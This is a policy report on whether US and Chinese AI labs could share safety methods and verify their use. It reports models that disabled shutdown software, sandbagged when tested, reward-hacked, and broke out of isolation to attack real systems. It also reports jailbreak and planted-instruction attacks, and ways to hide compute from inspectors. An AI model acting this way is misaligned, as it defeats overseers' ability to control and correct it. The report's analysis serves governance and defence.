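In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

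CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* explains, so its results leave out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek says a "risk control system" there deals with jailbreaks. But researchers at the China Media Project obtained instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax through the company's website, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*

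CAISI is not a neutral judge, and its announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that the report shows American AI "dominates". Its finding on jailbreaks is still credible, because the gap is very large and, according to Lingua Sinica, DeepSeek's own papers also reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models. American researchers had already published a great deal about training models to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek either gave this training low priority or could not do it well enough, and the tests cannot show which. If the problem was low priority, a better explanation of the methods would not have helped.

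In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so even governments with ready-made tests depend on a developer's technical arrangements.

Results from the autumn are mixed. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing and released it in August. The security company Irregular then found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, and completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, got round the model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

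DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1 Flash, looks better than its predecessors. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on it in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly instructed it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. A one-sentence instruction is easy to share, and any laboratory could try it immediately. But the model often seemed to notice that Fangcun was testing it, so the instruction may work less well in ordinary use.

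Chinese institutions can also test for the most serious dangers without American help. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of risk. According to QOSHE, the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several might deceive strategically. American developers report similar findings about their own models, so the two countries have a common subject to discuss, but their tests might still give the same model different scores.

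Another shared problem is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its developer did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* finds reports of the same behaviour across Chinese laboratories' technical papers. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that no patch can remove it, because long training towards an imperfect goal inevitably produces it. But one laboratory's remedy may not work in another, since the loopholes depend on each developer's tasks and graders.

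### Training methods on other models

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on training methods. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and checked the score. These models had two to seven billion parameters and came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI.

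For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied their chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. This is evidence that a method can still work on a different model, but the comparison concerns size and does not isolate the effect of moving a method from one developer's models to another's. Even the largest model had only about 33 billion parameters (4.7 times seven billion), whereas Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

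In two longer runs, 12 agents spent a week improving Zhipu AI's GLM-4-32B, and another 12 did the same for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An automated auditor rated ten kinds of harmful behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the Zhipu model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the Alibaba model. The agents searched for new methods in each run, so the results show that the search works on Chinese models, but they do not show that a finished method can be transferred from one model to another.

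Sharing the search program might therefore be more useful than sharing any method it finds. Chen and colleagues have published their program, but a Chinese laboratory would still need its own capable AI agent and a lot of computing power to run it, since each of the long runs used 96 advanced chips.

A safety method can improve results on the test used to develop it but not on other tests. When the agents worked on only one test of resistance to planted instructions, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other tests of the same weakness, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 per cent on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks each improved the score on their own test, but their winning methods made almost no average difference on the others. A rival that received a method with a single test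 could therefore report excellent progress even if its model was no safer than before.

The benefit of sharing a method also depends on which part the receiver gets. Agents closed 4.5 per cent of the gap on flattery when they could use any data but only standard fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They closed 18.7 per cent when they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4 per cent with no restriction on methods. Each figure comes from one run on one small model. The results suggest that a laboratory that shared its training examples but kept the rest of its method secret would pass on only a small part of the benefit.

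Along with the safety gains, scores for following instructions fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's check could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. In the Zhipu run, the method with the highest safety score scored more than twice as high as the winner, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. A Chinese developer might accept a different rate of such refusals and so choose a different method from the same search.

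Automated research could reduce the problem of tacit knowledge. In one experiment, each AI agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and a second AI system rejected any paper that left out a detail needed to repeat the work. This leaves much less of the method unwritten. No one has tested whether engineers at a rival company could use such a paper without help.

### Methods and data that have already crossed

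Chinese developers have adopted at least one important alignment method from the United States. Stanford researchers published direct preference optimization in 2023. It trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, which makes it simpler than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alibaba used it to train Qwen2.5, and it clearly helped produce a successful model. Its effect on safety is much less clear, because Alibaba also used it to improve general quality, and the 72-billion-parameter version still averaged 6.54 on the harm scale before Chen and colleagues' agents began work.

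Chinese research has also been used abroad. BeaverTails, a data set from Peking University, labels answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraChat, from Tsinghua, supplies ordinary conversations. Chen and colleagues report that 88 per cent of their agents' methods used public data, and they name both data sets as examples. Many of those methods made models safer, but nobody measured how much either data set contributed.

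Better cases are hard to find because Chinese developers publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released up to mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result of their own, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested more in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Without published results, outsiders cannot compare a company's models before and after it adopts a safety method.

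### What counts as safe

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in Chinese AI policy it includes control of political content. Rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". China's AI safety framework of September 2026 also warns of models that deceive evaluators or acquire resources without permission. But SemiAnalysis notes that the framework imposes no duties that depend on a model's capability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

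This kind of safety is visible in the models' answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. An American official would count a lower figure as an improvement, while a Chinese regulator might count it as a fault.

A model trained on another model's answers does not always pick up its political censorship. CTGT, an American company, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that, when asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while CTGT's model described evidence of "internment-type facilities". This suggests that training a model on another's answers about finance or mathematics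 need not transfer its political censorship. However, a single experiment cannot show that censorship never carries over, and CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it sells customised models.

RAND's point that human feedback can instil either government's values applies to most alignment training. The techniques that serve both governments best are those that do not depend on what a model should say:

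- Limits on an agent's access to networks and tools protect its owner whatever the owner believes.
- Reliable shutdown, and controls on copying a model, also keep the system under its owner's authority.
- Resistance to planted instructions stops outsiders from taking over an agent, which neither government wants.
- Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons concern answers that both governments want a model to refuse.

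Resistance to jailbreaks is useful to both American and Chinese laboratories, but for partly different purposes. Training that stops users from getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent can also stop them from getting it to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. An American laboratory that shared such a method would probably make Chinese censorship harder to evade. It could reduce this effect by limiting the shared examples and tests to weapons, though Chinese engineers could easily add their own.

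Honesty training is the most awkward case. The method for Gemma teaches a model to report what it believes even under pressure to say something else. If a Chinese model has learned from its data that the detention camps exist, and its developer has then trained it to deny this, effective honesty training could make it tell the truth and break the content rules. The developer could exempt political subjects, but that would teach the model that deception is sometimes correct, and nobody knows how widely the model would apply that lesson. Chinese developers would therefore have a strong reason to change or omit an American honesty method, even though deceptive AI may be what American officials worry about most.

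### More capable successors

Nearly all these tests cover released models, but the main fear is about systems that do not exist yet. A method that works today may fail on a model that is better at recognising when it is being tested. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash already seems to recognise many tests.

In their one experiment with a stronger successor, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. That is close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after its full training. But the two models are just two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, and both come from Anthropic. The experiment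 is therefore weak evidence about a model several years ahead, or about one from another company.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The danger is greatest for work that is hard to check, unlike Chen and colleagues' work on ten failures that existing tests could measure. A rival that received a faulty method and used the sender's tests would probably miss the same errors, so it would need some tests of its own.

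## How could a state tell that a shared method is in use?

If American engineers gave a Chinese laboratory a training method that stops AI agents from disabling their own shutdown software, the US government would want to check four claims:

1. The laboratory's engineers know how the method works.
2. They use it when they train models.
3. They use it on their most capable systems, including unreleased and military ones.
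4. It has the intended effect on those systems.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A laboratory might understand the method but skip it to save time, or use it on a public chatbot but not on an agent for the army. It might apply the method faithfully but get a poor result because the method does not suit its models. Officials who were 90 per cent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, would be only 66 per cent sure of all four. They would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each to reach the 93 per cent a state needed in the earlier sabotage example. Chinese officials who shared a method with an American company would face the same problem.

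The table gives a rough judgement of how much six kinds of evidence could contribute.

| Evidence | Status in late 2026 | Knows the method | Trains with it | Uses it on the strongest systems | Gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | In use | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Expert talks and exchanged documents | Talks in use; no known exchange of internal records | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
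| Tests of released models | In use | Weak | Moderate | None | Moderate, for those models |
| Outside evaluators in laboratories | Early programmes at two American companies | Strong | Strong | Strong, for systems they may see | Strong |
| Checks on chips and data centres | Some commercial parts; the rest is research | None | Weak | Moderate: they could reveal undeclared work | None |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Research prototypes | Weak | Strong | Strong, for declared systems | None |

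### What talks can show

Official statements are the easiest evidence to get and the least informative. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American non-profit, collects statements by Chinese leaders that suggest a wish to coordinate on AI. In one from 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The remark probably encourages Chinese officials to work on the problem, but a leader who planned to do nothing could have said the same.

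A state could get more detail from exchanged documents. A laboratory could hand over its written procedures or training records, and foreign engineers could ask about them and compare them with test results. A false record is easy to write, but the laboratory would have to keep it consistent with everything else the other state can observe.

Sheehan wants states to have confidence in a rival's understanding without trusting its intentions, which fits the theory of costly signals. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has used this theory to explain how rivals come to trust each other by taking steps that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by taking. A state loses almost nothing by talking, so talk should reveal very little about its intentions.

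Understanding of a method is hard to fake, because engineers who have never tried it will struggle to explain which settings failed and why. In an invented example, American officials are at first 50 per cent sure that a Chinese laboratory knows a method. Engineers who know the method give a convincing explanation nine times out of ten, and those who don't know it do so one time in ten. After hearing a convincing explanation, the officials should be 90 per cent sure that the laboratory knows the method.

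The same conversation is much weaker evidence that a laboratory uses the method. If laboratories that use it explain it convincingly 90 per cent of the time, and laboratories that know it but do not use it do so 80 per cent of the time, a convincing explanation raises confidence in its use only from 50 to 53 per cent. Sheehan's argument therefore holds for the first claim but gives little support to the other three.

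Sheehan would combine what Americans learn in talks with an analysis of China's interests. This approach helps most with methods that any owner of an AI system would want to use. For example, a Chinese developer that knows how to keep an agent from disabling its shutdown software has its own reasons to do so. The approach provides less assurance about honesty training, which could conflict with Chinese rules on political content.

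For the remaining claims, a useful signal would be easy for a government to give if it uses the method and hard if it does not. Inspections come close to this. Both governments would lose some secrets to inspectors, but only the one that had left out the method would risk exposure. Officials should not treat a refusal as proof of cheating, because AI laboratories have such valuable secrets that even an honest one might turn inspectors away.

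### Unequal access to released models

American officials can check some Chinese claims without anyone's permission. Once CAISI has downloaded an open-weight model, it can run as many tests as it likes without telling the developer what it is looking for. It can also retrain the model, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Chinese testers have to question the leading American models through the developer's own service, if they can get access at all. The company can see every question, and its filters may block an answer that the model itself would have given. Testers also cannot be sure which version of the model is answering. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way for a server to prove that a stated model produced a given answer. Such a proof would prevent a company from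 passing a test with one model and then secretly serving another under the same name. The method is at the research stage, and testers would still see only the model's answers.

This inequality affects what each government would want from an agreement. The United States can already examine released Chinese models closely, so it would mainly want access to unreleased ones. China would gain from access to both released and unreleased American models. If Washington asked to send inspectors to Hangzhou, Beijing would probably ask to send inspectors to San Francisco. The American advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, and they could stop at any time.

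Even complete access to a model's weights gives only indirect evidence of how its developer trained it. If a model lets people shut it down, the shared method may be responsible, or the developer may have solved the problem in another way. If the model resists, the developer may have ignored the method, or the method may have failed to transfer. A government that took every bad result as evidence of cheating would sometimes accuse an honest partner.

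Testers might do better if the shared method came with its own data. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish uncovering which data a laboratory used from checking a claim that it used a particular data set. The second task is narrower, and researchers are developing ways to do it. A positive result would support the claim that the laboratory trained with the method, though the laboratory could have trained on the data and left out another essential step.

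### Why a hidden project defeats these tests

A government could require the shared method for every public model and leave it out of a secret military one. Foreign testers who saw only the public models would find nothing wrong, however good their tests were.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of large-scale computing. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that a developer produced its models as it claims and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared uses, they have to account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

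The last task is the hardest, because a failed search does not prove there was nothing to find. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a fail-safe. Export controls make it harder to compile an inventory of chips, because a company that evaded them has a reason to hide what it bought. Beijing would also see an American effort to find China's chips as an attempt to enforce those controls.

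Dangerous systems can also go unnoticed when nobody is hiding them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Long before release, a misaligned model could start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to a warning, which can't be assessed by testing the model alone.

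People who work on a hidden project may be the best source of evidence about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that interviews and whistleblowers will be critical if states need verification soon, because both have been used before and need no new technology. But an engineer on a military project could go to prison for talking, and a rival could send a false informant. For example, the CIA concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man who brought it a document about the W-88, a US nuclear warhead.

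### Evaluators inside American laboratories

An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can read training code, question engineers and test models before release. This gives evidence on all four claims, but only for the systems the evaluator is allowed to see. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. No American law requires either company to keep its evaluators.

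Earlier outside testing gave the companies more control. METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account before it was published.

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

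OpenAI followed on 16 November by naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will check whether training rewarded models for covertly working against OpenAI, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A foreign government would want answers to much the same questions.

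| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Covert behaviour, over four months | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff Apollo speaks to |
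| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

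Several observers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack an employee's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

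Time also limits what inspectors can check. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at the company. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A foreign inspector checking a whole training programme would have far more material to review.

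The most substantial result so far from inside a laboratory comes from a METR project that began before the September pledges. METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

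McCandlish's reason applies even more strongly to China. The details that would convince a Chinese official that METR is right are often the ones Anthropic would least want a Chinese laboratory to have. Without them, the official must rely on an American non-profit chosen by an American company. An evaluator from a third country might be a little more credible in Beijing. Apollo Research, for example, was founded in London, but OpenAI chose it and limits what it can see. A team with both Chinese and American members might be more convincing, but neither company has announced one. None of the six assessments in the table covers military systems.

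American lawsuits may reveal evidence that no company would volunteer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but they give Chinese officials more to examine than a company's assurances.

### What Chinese rules provide

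China's main policy document on these dangers is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, drew up the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It released the text on 14 September at the opening of the country's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and attacked real systems to improve their test scores. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face attack. The framework also warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads.

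These passages are good evidence that Chinese experts know about the dangers but weak evidence that any laboratory acts on them, because the framework is guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework calls for developers to validate safety during training but gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to continuing access.

China's binding rules give the state more power than American evaluators have. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and some companies must complete a security assessment before launch. These duties apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. Zhao points out that merely publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as such a service, so the rules may not cover some of the models that matter most abroad.

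According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Beijing relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. It has begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

Neither the American nor the Chinese arrangement lets a foreign government see for itself what a laboratory is doing. American evaluators can publish much of what they find, but they have access only as long as the company allows it. Chinese inspectors, who have legal authority, answer to the government whose claims Washington wants to check.

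The two governments agree that closed models are a problem for outsiders, at least when the models are foreign. In its framework, TC260 criticizes closed models because their developers set safety rules alone and outsiders find these rules hard to audit. It also acknowledges that users of open models can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy.

### Checks on chips and data centres

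An AI chip could produce evidence about its own work. Some chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running. Cloud companies use this process, called attestation, to protect customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes tools built on this technology as feasible in the near term. But a government that owns the chips can open them and take its time tampering with them. Making attestation withstand such tampering still needs research.

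A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, would put a separate processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could record how much computing a training run used, which data went in and which training techniques the developer applied, and it could support a claim that certain operations did not take place. This information would be directly relevant to whether a laboratory trained with a shared method, but the same study rates FlexHEG as needing more research.

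Devices outside the chips would require less cooperation from chipmakers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. The recording device stores the time and a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The operator later has to show that its declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic. This could expose an undeclared project in a known data centre. The records are only raw evidence, so inspectors would need other methods to tell whether the declared work followed the rules.

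Electricity meters are simpler still, but a determined operator can deceive an inspector who relies on them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who controls the work, the precision of the calculations and the speed of the chips, while the inspector sees only the total power. If the operator of a 100-megawatt data centre found a way to do the declared work with 20 per cent less energy than the inspector expected, it could use the other 20 megawatts for secret work without causing an unusual meter reading. A meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran at all.

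Some safety methods operate while people use a model, not during training. For example, a monitor that watches AI agents has to run whenever an agent does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes checking that such methods are in use as difficult, because inspectors would have to know everywhere the model runs.

### Proving how a model was trained

Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers are trying to create records of training runs that outsiders can check. In proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights and notes which data it used between saves. A verifier then repeats some segments of the run and compares the results with the saved copies.

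The verifier can repeat a sample of segments from the training run instead of the whole run. If a laboratory had faked 5 per cent of its segments, repeating about 60 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it had faked only 1 per cent, the verifier would need to repeat about 300. A shared safety method may take up only a small part of training, so the verifier should choose most of the segments from that part.

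The same training step can give slightly different numbers on different chips, which makes exact comparison difficult. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments a model receives at each step, and accepts differences within a limit set by experiment. A dishonest developer might be able to make small changes that stay within that limit.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes that the developer is malicious and can collude with the program that records the proof. The verifier starts with the complete initial state of the model, then checks a series of hashes, which takes much less computation than repeating the training. For a safety method that comes late in training, the initial state would be a nearly finished model. Chinese developers who publish their base models might readily accept this condition, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to give a rival something close to their most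 valuable product.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it followed a procedure while keeping its model's weights secret, but these proofs require far too much computing for the largest training runs. Both sides could instead check the work on a neutral group of computers they both trust, though they would first have to agree on who builds and guards it.

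Even a perfect proof of training would establish only what the developer did to one model. It would not show that the method worked, and the developer could still deploy a different model. To rule out such a substitution, inspectors would have to combine the training proof with a proof of which model is answering queries and a search for undeclared computing.

### Hidden flaws in the checking tools

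A state is more likely to trust a verification tool that its own engineers helped build. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear testing during the Cold War, and Bucknall and colleagues credit their Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control. But an engineer on a joint project could also plant what they call a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance.

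One proposal is to develop verification tools in the open and pay large rewards to anyone who reports a flaw. A government that finds a flaw in public code can secretly exploit it, but the rewards reduce this danger by giving many other people a reason to look for the same flaw. They work best if independent experts in several countries take part, since a Chinese or American engineer might come under pressure not to report a flaw that helps his own government.

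Open code gives less assurance about hardware, because a manufacturer can publish one design and build another. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of the devices and install the rest. If ten devices in a batch of 100 had a hidden change, a sample of 20 would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one device had it, the chance would fall to 20 per cent. Inspectors would also have to recognise the change when they saw it.

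Inspections can become a way to spy. Inspectors in a data centre could learn which chips and security systems it uses and where they are vulnerable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This would make civilian AI easier to inspect, but a state could still keep its military AI on sites that inspectors are not allowed to enter.
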